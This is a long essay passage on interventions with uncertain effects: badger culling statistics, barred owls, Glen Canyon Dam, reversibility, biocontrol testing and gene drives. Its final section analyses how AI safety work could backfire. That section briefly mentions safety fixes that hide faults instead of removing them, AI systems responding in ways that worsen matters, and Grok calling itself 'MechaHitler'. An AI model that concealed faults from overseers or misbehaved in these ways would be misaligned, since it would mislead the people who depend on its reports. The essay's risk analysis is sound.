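The researchers counted herd breakdowns, which are outbreaks of tuberculosis in a herd. They called a breakdown confirmed if a slaughtered animal had typical lesions or if a laboratory grew the bacterium from it.

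In 2003 an interim analysis found about 27% more confirmed breakdowns in areas with local culling than in areas with none, so the government stopped local culling. Trials that stop early because of a striking result tend to exaggerate the effect, so the true increase may have been smaller.

The proposed explanation was that culling disturbs the surviving badgers. Badgers live in groups that defend territories, and killing some of them disrupts these groups. Later field studies found that badgers in culled areas ranged more widely and mixed more, that more of them carried the infection, and that each infected badger could contact more herds. Local culling might therefore disturb badgers without removing enough of them to offset the disturbance. Widespread culling would leave few badgers inside the area but disturb those around its edge.

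The main results, which Christl Donnelly and colleagues published in 2006, fitted this explanation. Widespread culling reduced confirmed breakdowns inside the culled areas by an estimated 18.7% (95% confidence interval 6.2% to 29.4%). On farms up to two kilometres outside, breakdowns rose by 28.8% (5.0% to 57.9%).

### The edge of the cull

With a benefit inside and harm outside, the sign of the net effect depends on the size of the cull, because a larger area has less edge for each square kilometre inside. Take a circular area of 100 square kilometres that would have 100 breakdowns without culling. The two-kilometre ring around it covers 83 square kilometres and, if farms there are equally at risk, would have 83 breakdowns. The change in the total is

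−0.187 × 100 + 0.288 × 83 = +5,

so the cull backfires. In a circle of 400 square kilometres, the cull would prevent 75 breakdowns inside and cause 44 outside, for a net reduction of about 30. With these estimates the sign changes at about 155 square kilometres.

The sign of culling's net effect also depends on when it is measured. In a companion paper, Mills and colleagues report that the harm outside the culled areas tended to shrink with each annual cull, and that the estimated net effect became beneficial after the fourth. *The Duration of the Effects of Repeated Widespread Badger Culling on Cattle Tuberculosis* (Jenkins, Woodroffe and Donnelly, 2010) reports that the harm outside disappeared once culling ended, and that three years later the benefit inside was no longer detectable. A later analysis with data up to March 2013, however, found about 26% fewer confirmed breakdowns in the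 culled areas over the whole period after the trial.

The scientists who ran the trial concluded in 2007 that culling could not meaningfully help control the disease in cattle. The government later used the same results to plan culls that would cover larger areas, last four years and kill at least 70% of the badgers.

### Counts and rates

Torgerson and colleagues reanalysed the published data and concluded that there was too little evidence of any effect, inside or outside the culled areas. One of the ten triplets illustrates the problem they raised. Its culled area had 72 confirmed breakdowns and its unculled area had 40, but the culled area also had more herds, 245 against 131. The yearly rate per herd was therefore slightly lower with culling, at 6.1% against 6.3%.

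Across all ten triplets, there were 404 confirmed breakdowns in areas with widespread culling and 478 in areas without it, or 7.1 and 7.9 per 100 herds per year. Just outside, the rates were 6.6 around culled areas and 6.2 around unculled ones. These figures are not adjusted for how much tuberculosis each area had before the trial. The culled area had a lower rate than the unculled area in six triplets and a higher rate in four, ranging from a third of the unculled area's rate to 2.4 times that rate.

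Everyone agrees that an analysis must allow for the number of herds. The 2006 model estimated from the data how breakdowns depend on herd numbers, and the result implied that doubling the herds would raise breakdowns by only about 3%. Torgerson and colleagues found this unbelievable and assumed that doubling the herds doubles the breakdowns. Mills and colleagues replied that strict proportionality is a strong assumption, which the data may not support.

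A government-commissioned panel also looked at the dispute. Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues (2025), in *Bovine TB strategy review update*, agreed that rates were the more natural thing to analyse, but modelled the odds of a breakdown instead of the number. The estimates for confirmed breakdowns compare as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Analysis | Inside culled areas | Up to 2 km outside |
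|---|---|---|
| Original model (2006) | −18.7% (−29.4 to −6.2) | +28.8% (+5.0 to +57.9) |
| Breakdowns proportional to herds and time, narrower margins | −13.7% (−25.2 to −0.4) | +10.0% (−9.1 to +33.0) |
| Breakdowns proportional to herds, wider margins | −13.6% (−31.3 to +8.6) | +9.8% (−18.9 to +48.7) |
| Godfray and colleagues | −17% (−30 to −3) | No estimate |

All four estimates for the culled areas are reductions of between 13% and 19%, and the dispute is mainly about whether chance could explain them. The increase outside is less certain, because the estimate falls by about two thirds when breakdowns are assumed to be proportional to the number of herds. In the 100-square-kilometre example, using the second row's estimates, the cull would prevent about 14 breakdowns inside and cause about 8 outside, so the total would fall by 5 instead of rising by 5.

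Torgerson and colleagues also objected that the original model estimated 13 quantities from only 20 data points (ten culled areas and ten unculled). This risks overfitting, where a model fits chance variation in the data instead of a general pattern. They further objected that a standard score that penalises complexity favoured simpler models, which left out both the triplets and the effect of culling. Mills and colleagues answered that this score measures predictive accuracy, while the trial's purpose was to estimate an effect, and that models without a culling effect often matched the data poorly. Leaving out the triplets also discards the matching that the designers built into the trial.

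The other objection concerns unconfirmed breakdowns, in which live cattle test positive but nobody finds the disease after slaughter. Routine meat inspection detects fewer than half of infected animals, so many unconfirmed cases are probably real. Torgerson and colleagues found no clear effect of culling when they counted all breakdowns, and the original researchers hadn't either. But the interval from the original method runs from a 23% reduction to a 10% increase, so it doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

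Mills and colleagues also fitted models that give a direct probability that culling helped inside the culled areas, and reported figures between 91.2% and 99.5%. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025) replied in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial* that five of the eight models contained errors. Some were supposed to treat breakdowns as proportional to herds, but the code left this out. If that is correct, the high probabilities provide little evidence about whether culling helped under the disputed assumption.

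Godfray and colleagues concluded that the trial provides weaker evidence for a benefit than its first analyses suggested, and that "reasonable people can disagree" about how to analyse it. This seems about right. The title *Absence of effects* overstates the result, because a wide interval that includes zero is not evidence that the effect is zero.

The argument continued after the panel reported. British Wildlife's *Bovine tuberculosis; badgers finally in the clear* argues that, because of the statistical errors, the link between badgers and the disease in cattle no longer holds. The Badger Crowd's *Two new systematic reviews of badgers and bovine TB control science* (2026), from a site that campaigns against culling, describes a preprint on 25 field studies. Its main criticism is that most of the studies assumed badgers were causing many of the breakdowns. Genetic studies of the bacterium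 offer separate evidence, but results vary by place. In the trial areas, infection seems to have passed from badgers to cattle about twice as often as the other way, while at a site in Northern Ireland it passed mostly from cattle to badgers. The Badger Crowd also describes a second review, which attributes the apparent importance of badgers to uneven sampling.

### The culls that followed

From 2013, farmers' groups in England culled badgers under government licences covering almost 33,000 square kilometres, and by July 2025 they had killed 247,278. A 2024 analysis of 52 of these areas found that confirmed tuberculosis breakdowns in cattle herds fell by 56% (interval 41% to 69%).

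This is three times the reduction in the trial, and it comes from 52 culled areas instead of ten. Yet it is weaker evidence about badgers, because nobody assigned the culls at random, and from 2017 herds in the culled areas also had to be given a more sensitive blood test after confirmed breakdowns. Between 2017 and 2021 this test led to the slaughter of an estimated 19,580 infected animals. Godfray and colleagues think that culling probably contributed to the decline in breakdowns, partly because some of the decline came before the blood test became compulsory. But they say it is statistically impossible to separate the effects of culling and testing.

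### Removing barred owls

An experiment with owls in the western United States gave a much clearer answer. Barred owls spread from eastern North America to the Pacific coast during the twentieth century. They are larger and more aggressive than the threatened northern spotted owl, and they drive it from its territories. Logging had also destroyed much of the old-growth forest where spotted owls live, so managers could not tell from the spotted owl's decline alone how much harm the barred owls were doing.

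David Wiens and colleagues published the results of the experiment in 2021. Field crews shot barred owls in parts of several study areas in Washington, Oregon and California and left them alone in other parts. Biologists had tracked the spotted owls for years beforehand, so they could compare trends before and after removal as well as between areas with and without it. Removal strongly improved the spotted owls' survival and had a weaker positive effect on the number of new birds joining the population. The spotted owl population declined by 0.2% a year where crews removed barred owls and by 12.1% a year where they didn't. At those rates, 1,000 spotted owls would become 980 after ten years with removal and 275 without it.

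Removal therefore stopped the decline but did not lead to a recovery during the experiment. Barred owls also move back in when the shooting stops. In August 2024 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan that allows killing up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. Animal welfare groups sued, and in October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to cancel the plan. Opponents object to killing so many owls and doubt that the government can keep removing them over such a large area. The experiment could not resolve either objection, because it measured what happens to spotted owls while removal continues.

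### Surprises below Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam stands on the Colorado River in Arizona, upstream of the Grand Canyon. It traps the sand that used to build beaches along the river and releases cold water that suits introduced rainbow trout better than the native humpback chub, an endangered fish. In 1997 the US government set up an adaptive management programme that uses the dam to run experiments. Its managers have released artificial floods, changed the daily flow and removed trout.

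*Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program Progress and Immediate Challenges* reports that the adult chub population grew by an estimated 50% between 2001 and 2008, trout numbers fell by 90% in the removal experiments, and sandbars reappeared after an artificial flood. However, the chub might have recovered without the trout removals. Lewis Coggins, Michael Yard and William Pine reported in 2011 that trout had also declined in a stretch of river where nobody was removing them. Drought had meanwhile lowered the reservoir behind the dam, so the dam released warmer water, which favours chub.

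The floods had mixed effects too. *Using Large-Scale Flow Experiments to Rehabilitate Colorado River Ecosystem Function* reports that they move sand from the riverbed to the shore, and that spring floods increase the river's food supply by disturbing the bed. But later flows wash the new sandbars away, and more young trout survived after a spring flood in 2008. Trout compete with chub and eat them, so a flood that rebuilds beaches could harm the fish the programme is trying to protect.

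*Surprise and opportunity for learning in Grand Canyon* concludes that none of the programme's field experiments had produced clear advice for managers, and that most of the learning came from results the models had not predicted. Walters, in *Surprise and Opportunity in Adaptive Management of the Grand Canyon Aquatic Ecosystem*, blamed inadequate monitoring and natural changes that coincided with the experiments. He added that the surprises dismayed stakeholders who had expected too much. Monitoring did, however, reveal the trout's response to the spring flood.

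### How often do managers carry out adaptive management?

Glen Canyon is unusual because managers there did run experiments. In a 2007 review of about 100 attempts at adaptive management, Walters found that most had never led to an experiment, and that the few that did had serious monitoring problems. Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer searched the literature in 2013 and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, but only 61 of them claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data.

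*Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* (2025) puts the last result at "fewer than 1%" of studies. The figure is correct but makes the record look worse than it is, because most of the 1,336 articles did not describe a project. Among actual projects, the share was 13 out of 54, or 24%. The same paper cites a review by Lucy Rist and colleagues, in which fewer than 5% of 187 studies reported successful adaptive management and none calculated its costs or benefits. These figures probably understate how often managers learn from their work, since they may do so without publishing.

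Monitoring is often the first thing managers cut, because it costs money every year and its benefits may come long after the current budget ends. The review *Adaptive Management* observes that many managers believe they already know what to do and would rather spend the money on conservation itself. Others monitor something and assume this makes their project adaptive, even if they have no rival predictions to test.

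Experiments can also look too risky. Managers have to admit that they do not know what works, which many regard as a confession of incompetence. They must also treat some places in a way that may turn out to be worse, and few managers of a threatened species would volunteer to do that. The owl experiment was convincing because crews left barred owls alone in some areas, where the spotted owls kept declining by 12% a year.

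Results may come too late to be useful. The main findings of the badger trial appeared eight years after the first culls, and large-scale culling began seven years after that. The trial's teams trapped badgers in cages, but by 2020 contractors in the later culls were killing more than three quarters of their badgers by shooting them in the open. Godfray and colleagues now think the trial offers little or no guidance on how to design a cull.

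Even timely results can go unused if nobody has to act on them. *Capitalizing on integrated landscape approaches for wildfire risk mitigation in the Mediterranean region* describes a project in Spain that pays for livestock grazing to reduce the vegetation that fuels fires, and checks how much the animals remove. The project's managers had planned to adapt it as they learned, but apparent early success and institutional inertia kept them from doing so. The American duck programme avoids this problem because officials must set new hunting rules every year and have agreed in advance how the latest duck count will affect those rules.

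### What can a trial settle?

A trial can settle the sign of an effect that is large compared with the other differences between sites. The owl experiment met this condition, with a gap of about 12 percentage points a year, but the badger trial may not have. If widespread culling reduces confirmed breakdowns by 14%, a trial of that size would probably miss the effect. Using the wider margins in the table above, it would have at best a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant result. Raising the chance to 80% would take about fifty triplets instead of ten, which would cost nearly £250 million at the same cost per triplet.

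Even with random assignment, researchers still have to decide what to count, how far from the site to look and when to stop counting. The badger researchers chose their main analysis before they had the data, and an independent auditor reviewed it. This made it harder to pick a favourable method afterwards, but could not guarantee that they had chosen the best one.

A trial also can't determine how many badgers it is worth killing to prevent one breakdown. Godfray and colleagues leave that judgement to ministers, though they still think culling had some benefit for cattle. Officials let England's last cull licence end when it came up for renewal in 2026, according to ShootingUK's *Badger cull ends* (2026). That November, the government adopted a strategy to eliminate bovine TB by 2038 without a return to culling, according to FarmingUK's *New bovine TB strategy adopted as 20,000 cattle slaughtered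 in a year* (2026). Wales also ruled out intensive culling on the English model that month, but The Badger Crowd complains in *Welsh government announcement on badgers* (2026) that the Welsh government is still considering other kinds of cull.

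## When is an intervention reversible enough to try?

Managers who are unsure whether an intervention will help or harm can try it with less risk if they can correct a mistake. Reversibility is how fully people can undo an action and its consequences, how quickly, and at what cost. The British government could stop local badger culling when early results counted against it. Officials on Moorea had no such option with the rosy wolfsnail, which was already breeding in the forest by the time it was eating the native snails.

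### Stopping, fading and undoing

People often call an intervention reversible because they can stop it. Conservation staff who feed kakapo can stop at the end of a season, but an insect released to control a weed keeps reproducing whatever its managers decide.

An intervention's effects may persist after it stops. The estimated harm around the badger culls faded after culling ended, but a snail species driven extinct by an introduced predator does not return when people stop releasing the predator. Good effects can also fade. Shooting barred owls benefits spotted owls only as long as somebody keeps paying for it.

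If an intervention's effects last, somebody needs the means and the authority to undo them. Engineers could have undone the Santee River diversion, and managers could catch Maria Island's devils, but politics was an obstacle in both cases. On Macquarie Island, managers had the money and the authority to remove the rabbits.

### The value of waiting

Economists have worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, while leaving the land alone keeps both options open. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it now has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. The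 argument applies even to someone who has no special fear of losses and cares only about expected value.

The action in the earlier pilot example has a 55% chance of +10 and a 45% chance of −10. Suppose one tenth of the gain or loss arrives before anyone knows the sign, and the rest comes afterwards.

If managers can undo the action, they can start now and continue only if the sign turns out to be good. The first tenth is worth 0.1 on average, and the expected value is

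0.1 × (0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10) + 0.55 × 9 = 0.1 + 4.95 = 5.05.

If the action is permanent, they must also accept the later losses, and acting now is worth only 1, as in the pilot example.

Managers who wait give up the first tenth. If the sign will become known anyway, perhaps because another island is trying the same thing, they can then act only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.55 × 9 = 4.95. But if only acting can reveal the sign, managers who wait for an answer will wait forever and get 0. Taking the permanent action late, still without knowing the sign, would be worth 0.9, which is less than acting at once.

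| How the sign becomes known | Act now, can undo | Act now, permanent | Wait for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It emerges anyway | 5.05 | 1 | 4.95 |
| Only acting reveals it | 5.05 | 1 | 0 |

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that this is the value of learning conditional on preservation. In the example, waiting is worth 4.95 with learning and 0.9 without it, so the quasi-option value is 4.05. The quasi-option value is zero if nothing will be learned during the delay.

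Real interventions usually fall between the two extremes of the table. Let q be the probability that somebody will have the money and authority to undo the action if it turns out badly. Undoing it saves 9 units in the 45% of cases where the action is harmful, so acting now is worth

1 + 0.45 × 9 × q = 1 + 4.05q.

With q at one half, this comes to about 3. If the sign will become clear anyway, acting now is better than waiting only when q is above about 98%. If only acting can reveal the sign, acting now is better whatever q is. Two managers who agree about the odds and the stakes can therefore disagree about whether to go ahead, because only one of them expects to learn something by waiting.

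These figures also assume that managers must act everywhere or nowhere. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need changing when people can develop part of the land. Suppose managers take the permanent action at a tenth of their sites, learn the sign there, and extend it to the rest only if it is good. The expected value is

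0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4.95 = 4.56,

which is much better than acting everywhere at once, even though nobody can undo the trial. But this works only if the sites are alike and the effects stay where they are. An insect that can fly to the other nine tenths of the sites may turn a small release into a large one.

### Moving species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature has written guidelines for moving animals and plants, *Guidelines for Reintroductions and Other Conservation Translocations* (2013), which one of its specialist groups still calls the reference standard. The guidelines treat returning a species to its former range as less risky than releasing it somewhere new, where it may become invasive and do damage that appears only decades later.

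According to the summary, a translocation should not proceed if the risk is high or "uncertainty remains about risks and their impacts". Taken literally, this would forbid every translocation, since some uncertainty always remains. The main text is narrower. It advises against releases outside a species' native range when "substantial uncertainty" remains, and recommends looking for alternatives. It also advises managers to weigh the risk against the expected benefit, and to check the habitat more thoroughly when a bad outcome would be harder to reverse.

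Refusing to proceed under uncertainty is sensible if studies or other people's releases will show whether a release would do more good than harm. If only a release can show this, the rule prevents managers from ever finding out. The guidelines leave some room for this case by allowing a trial release to answer questions such as why the species disappeared from the area. But managers must monitor the consequences and be able to mitigate or reverse any unacceptable impact.

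Every plan should also include an exit strategy. IUCN advises managers to decide in advance what would indicate failure and how long they would tolerate it. Without such a stopping rule, managers may keep adjusting a failing project because each new adjustment seems easier than giving up. IUCN also counts unacceptable side effects as a reason to stop, so a project can end even if the translocated animals are doing well. If the Maria Island programme had adopted such a rule for seabirds, the 2016 surveys might have triggered it.

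Deciding to end an intervention may not be enough to reverse it, however. The most obvious remedy is to remove the animals, but the guidelines warn that this may be possible only very soon after they establish themselves, when the harm may not yet be visible. At Flathead Lake, a rule to stop once damage was visible would have taken effect years too late. Managers would have needed a rule triggered by an earlier sign, such as the first shrimp in the lake, and a way to remove the shrimp at that point.

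Money is another obstacle. IUCN warns that if a species becomes a pest, the cost of repair may be very high and the project's own funds will not cover it. The people who would have to pay may therefore not be the ones who chose to proceed. A plan that names a removal method but no source of money has a low q.

### Testing insects before release

People who release an insect to control a weed usually cannot remove it afterwards, so they try to learn the sign of its effect beforehand. In host-range tests, researchers offer the insect a series of plants and record whether it feeds, lays eggs or develops on them. They concentrate on the weed's relatives, which are the most likely to be harmed. Waiting for these tests is useful because they provide some evidence about the sign while the insect is still caged.

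*The Biological Control of Weeds Book*, from Landcare Research in New Zealand, describes a stem-mining insect that looked extremely promising against broom, an invasive shrub. Researchers abandoned it when tests showed it might damage kowhai, a native tree. The book adds that some damage to other plants may be acceptable if leaving the weed alone would do more damage. The baseline for that comparison is an area where the weed is spreading, not an undisturbed one.

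A caged insect or mite may accept plants that it would ignore outdoors. The gorse spider mite laid eggs on dwarf beans during testing but never colonises beans in the field. Researchers therefore sometimes test both indoors and outdoors. The tests can also miss harm, because they measure what an animal can eat and not how it will affect the rest of the food web. An insect that eats only the weed might still feed a predator that then attacks other species.

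Strict testing can block interventions that would have worked, and these losses are hard to see. *Successes We May Not Have Had*, by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, examines five insects and mites that successfully controlled weeds in the United States. Tests before their release had generally predicted the risk to other plants accurately or overestimated it. The paper compares the five with insects that American regulators had recently refused, and concludes that regulators would probably approve none of the five today.

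This is good evidence that the current rules would block some useful agents, but not that the rules are too strict overall. Hinz and colleagues chose these five agents because the agents had worked, and a fair assessment would also count the harmful agents that the rules would have kept out. Regulators will find it hard to make that assessment from experience, because somebody may eventually notice the damage from a harmful insect they approved, but nobody can see how many weeds a useful insect they refused would have killed.

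The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty on plant pests, has a standard for these releases, which regulators are now revising. *Specification Revision of ISPM 3* (IPPC, 2026) proposes that the new version describe the documents an importer needs, including information on the agent's host specificity, spread, impacts, benefits and uncertainties. Asking for the benefits as well as the risks should at least make it easier to see what would be lost by refusing a release.

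### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Researchers hope to use drives against malaria, either by reducing the number of mosquitoes or by making them unable to carry the parasite. Conservationists have also considered using drives against invasive species.

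A simplified case shows how fast a drive could spread. Suppose every mosquito with one copy of the drive passes it to all its offspring, and carrying it does no harm. If the drive starts at 1% of the gene pool, the share without it after n generations is

0.99^(2ⁿ).

After six generations the drive has reached 47%, and after nine it has passed 99%. A modification that has no drive and halves the number of surviving offspring would fall from 1% to about 0.002% in the same nine generations. Real drives are less efficient and mosquitoes can evolve resistance, but managers could still correct a mistake more easily with the modification that has no drive, and perhaps could not correct one with the drive at all.

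The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes*, revised in 2021, distinguishes self-limiting from self-sustaining modifications. People can stop releasing self-limiting mosquitoes and expect the modification to disappear. The benefit disappears too, so they must keep paying for new releases. A self-sustaining gene drive could protect people cheaply for years, but any unforeseen effect would be harder to reverse.

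Some designs fall in between. A high-threshold drive spreads only if modified mosquitoes make up a large enough share of the population, and otherwise declines. A few strays are therefore unlikely to start an invasion elsewhere. In principle, people could also reverse the drive by releasing enough ordinary mosquitoes to push that share below the threshold.

The WHO framework recommends testing in four phases:

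1. Researchers study the mosquitoes in a laboratory or another indoor facility.
2. They test them in a large outdoor cage or at an isolated site.
3. They release them in a series of larger open trials and measure the effect on infection or disease.
4. Health authorities adopt them and continue to monitor safety and effectiveness.

Researchers should set criteria for proceeding or stopping before each new phase. In trials that measure disease, an independent board should review the data during the trial. A gene drive is ready for the field only if there is good reason to expect that the modified mosquitoes will harm people no more than wild ones do, and harm the ecosystem no more than conventional mosquito control does.

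Phased testing works least well for the designs that need it most. WHO concedes that once a self-sustaining gene drive that can spread widely leaves the laboratory, separate phases may be impossible, and testing may become a series of expanding releases. Some researchers have proposed releasing self-limiting mosquitoes first, to gain experience while they can still stop. They could learn how modified mosquitoes behave outdoors, but not what a permanent modification would do over decades, because a self-limiting one dies out within a few generations.

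No one has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa. Nation's *'Gene drive mosquitoes' set for 2029 release to fight malaria* reports that Tanzanian scientists plan the continent's first trial by 2029. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* reports that the research consortium Target Malaria released a small number of modified mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso in 2025. The consortium had biosafety, environmental and community approval, but national authorities ordered it to suspend its work that August. If those mosquitoes had carried a self-sustaining gene drive, the order could have prevented further releases but not the spread of the drive.

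In October 2025, IUCN adopted a policy on synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, which includes gene drives. The policy neither supports nor opposes the technology. Under the policy, projects should proceed in stages, with criteria at each stage for whether to continue, and risk assessments should cover people's ability to repair any harm. If a project needs a risk management plan, the plan should include enforceable conditions on containment, monitoring and emergency responses. Risks and benefits should have separate assessments, and both should consider what would happen if nobody acted. Regulators should also settle who is liable for damage, which affects whether there will be money to undo it.

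At the same congress, members voted on a stricter alternative, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025). It proposed that members not consider releasing modified wild organisms that could reproduce and spread, including those with gene drives. It would presumably have allowed sterile insects, so the proposed limit was roughly the point where people can no longer stop an intervention. GMWatch, a site critical of genetic engineering, reports in *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) that the motion failed by one vote. In *Innovation Wins* (2025), Revive & Restore, a group that promotes biotechnology in conservation, puts support for the adopted policy at 88%. Conservationists therefore broadly agree on testing in stages, but are almost evenly divided on whether to rule out self-spreading organisms for now.

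### When delay is the irreversible choice

In Arrow and Fisher's example, leaving the land alone keeps every option open, but a declining species may die out if it is left alone. Biologists had followed the decline of the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small Australian bat, since the 1990s, but the government did not approve an attempt to capture the last ones for breeding until mid-2009. Biologists last recorded the bat that August.

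Waiting can also make a later rescue more dangerous. IUCN points out that while a species is still numerous, the main risk of moving some animals is to the place that receives them. As the original population shrinks, taking animals from it becomes riskier, while the risk to the destination stays the same. But its guidelines list inaction among the alternatives to consider, because a species sometimes adapts or shifts its range without help.

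To include this danger in the earlier example, suppose that waiting would reveal the intervention's sign, but the species has a probability d of dying out first. Waiting is then worth 4.95 × (1 − d). At 55/45 odds, a permanent action is worth 1, so it beats waiting only if d is above about 80%. If the chance of benefit is 80%, the permanent action is worth 6 and waiting is worth 7.2 × (1 − d), so acting now is better if d is above one in six. The risk of extinction is therefore a strong argument for a permanent intervention when managers already have good reason to expect it to help, and a weaker one when they can barely tell its sign. If they can undo the intervention, any risk of extinction is a further reason to start at once.

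Delay also does permanent harm when no species is at stake. Think Global Health complains that campaigners often describe the risks of using gene drives vividly but barely mention the risks of doing nothing. It cites a WHO estimate of 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024. If a gene drive would eventually prevent a tenth of such deaths (an invented figure), each year of delay would lead to about 61,000 more deaths. A regulator who postpones a trial therefore has not avoided irreversible harm, though this doesn't show that a drive would be safe.

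### Adjusting the pace

Managers can sometimes avoid choosing between acting and waiting by acting more slowly. Managers in San Francisco Bay wanted to remove an invasive hybrid of *Spartina*, or cordgrass, from the salt marshes. UC Davis' *When eradicating invasive species threatens endangered species recovery* explains that the California clapper rail, an endangered bird found only in the bay, had come to depend on this grass for nesting. Its native habitat had slowly disappeared, partly because of development and the *Spartina* itself.

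In 2014 the ecologist Alan Hastings and colleagues published a model of the problem. If managers cared only about removing the invasive *Spartina*, or only about restoring native plants, the best plan was to work as fast as possible. If they also had to protect the rail, the best plan was to remove the *Spartina* more gently over a longer period. According to High Country News' *The cordgrass and the clapper rail*, managers would plant clumps of native grass as they went and remove the last of the *Spartina* only once the native marsh was well established.

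Suppose the invasive *Spartina* has room for 100 pairs of rails, and each year's planting of native grass eventually makes room for ten more. If crews remove all the *Spartina* in two years, there is room for only 20 pairs at the end of the second year. If they remove a tenth each year, there is room for 100 pairs throughout. The slower plan also gives managers time to discover a mistake. If none of the native grass survived, they could notice after three years and stop with room for 70 pairs, while the fast plan would have left none. But the slower plan takes more money and persistence, because the remaining *Spartina* keeps spreading and crews must cut back the new growth.

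In this case managers could stop removing the grass at any time, and it would probably grow back. But a rail that lives nowhere else might not survive until it did. If managers removed the grass only as fast as the native plants grew, they could keep each step small enough to correct before the birds ran out of places to nest.

Hastings sees a similar problem in the American Southwest, where endangered willow flycatchers now shelter in tamarisk, an invasive tree. High Country News cautions that occasional examples like these do not prove that conservationists should abandon eradication in general. A gradual approach also fails against species that recover quickly. A crew that killed a tenth of an island's rats each year would never finish, because the survivors would replace the dead ones within months.

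## How could work meant to make AI safer do harm?

Killing the cats on Macquarie Island helped the rabbits, which harmed the plants. Most arguments that AI safety work could do harm follow the same pattern. The work achieves its immediate aim, or seems to, and then companies, governments, other researchers or the AI systems themselves respond in a way that makes matters worse. Biologists debating what happened on Macquarie Island had rabbit counts as evidence, whereas most of the evidence about AI is reasoning about what people would probably do.

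| Pathway | How it would do harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI | Safety techniques, money or publicity help companies build powerful systems sooner | Argument and disputed history |
| Clearing the way for deployment | Solving visible problems removes a reason to wait while hidden ones remain | Argument |
| False assurance | A fix hides a fault instead of removing it | One measurement in a small training run; argument about wider effects |
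| Displacing a better approach | A weaker idea attracts the people and money | Argument |
| Weak regulation | One company does less because the law makes another do more | Mathematical model |
| Polarisation | Advocacy turns people against the cause | Argument and anecdote |
| Trading one risk for another | Keeping AI in few hands makes it easier to control and easier to abuse | Argument |

### Speeding up AI

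A safety technique can speed up the growth of AI capabilities by making AI systems more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, helped develop RLHF to get AI to do what people want. It also helped turn models that only continued a text into chatbots that people would pay for. Revenue from chatbots attracts investment, which pays for more capable models, and these may arrive before anyone has learned to control them.

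How much harm this did depends on what would have happened otherwise. Companies that wanted to sell chatbots had good reason to look for such a method, so safety researchers may have brought it forward by only a year or two. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2025) restates Christiano's defence that researchers must learn to align today's models, or make them pursue the goals people intend, before they can align far more capable ones. Dai would ask in return whether some less obvious problems would be safer to work on.

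Avoiding such research can also do harm. One commenter on Dai's essay complained that fear of advancing capabilities keeps people from thinking concretely about alignment, and has probably prevented more progress on safety than on capabilities. Another had the opposite impression but admitted that the question would be hard to study without bias.

### The founding of three AI companies

Some people in the field believe that AI safety work sped up AI most by helping to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2010, the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, helped to organise a conference through which DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors. OpenAI began in 2015, partly because its founders feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would control powerful AI. Open Philanthropy, a funder that Holden Karnofsky then ran, awarded OpenAI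 a $30 million grant in 2017. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of making AI safer, and Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to safety research, led its first large investment round. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate progress towards human-level AI.

This is good evidence that people worried about AI contributed to all three companies, but weak evidence about what would have happened without them. Google had its own deep-learning group before it bought DeepMind, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Other companies might have reached the same point a few years later, with less interest in safety. Whether the delay would have been worth more than the interest in safety is a matter of judgement. Biologists on Moorea could compare their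 results with areas that had no wolfsnails, but nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the people who worried about it.

Each company also changed the baseline for judging the next. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would have been 20% with none of the three, 30% with DeepMind and OpenAI, and 25% with Anthropic as well (all invented figures). In this example, founding Anthropic lowered the risk by five percentage points, although founding all three companies raised it by five. Someone could therefore consistently defend founding Anthropic and regret the events that led to it.

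Whether Anthropic does harm by staying in business depends on what would happen if it quit. Karnofsky, who works there, told Wiblin that its rivals would welcome that. If he is right, quitting now would probably do little to slow them down, but this doesn't settle whether founding the company was a mistake.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Dai argues that safety research can do harm even if it adds nothing to capabilities. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they know of a serious unsolved problem. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

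Suppose a company will deploy a powerful system as soon as researchers have solved every problem its leaders know about. The leaders know about one problem, which researchers will solve in year six, but not about a second, which they will solve in year eight. People will therefore use the system for two years with a dangerous fault. If extra effort solves the known problem by year four, people will use the faulty system for four years. If someone instead shows the leaders the hidden problem, they will wait until year eight to deploy. Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

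A commenter called the weak point in this argument "the halt assumption", because leaders might go ahead even when they can see that a problem is unsolved. The commenter's example was xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, about a week before the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If the leaders in the example above would deploy in year five whatever happened, solving the visible problem in year four would do good, because they would launch with one dangerous fault instead of two. Whether ordinary safety research does good or harm therefore depends on how cautious the leaders are.

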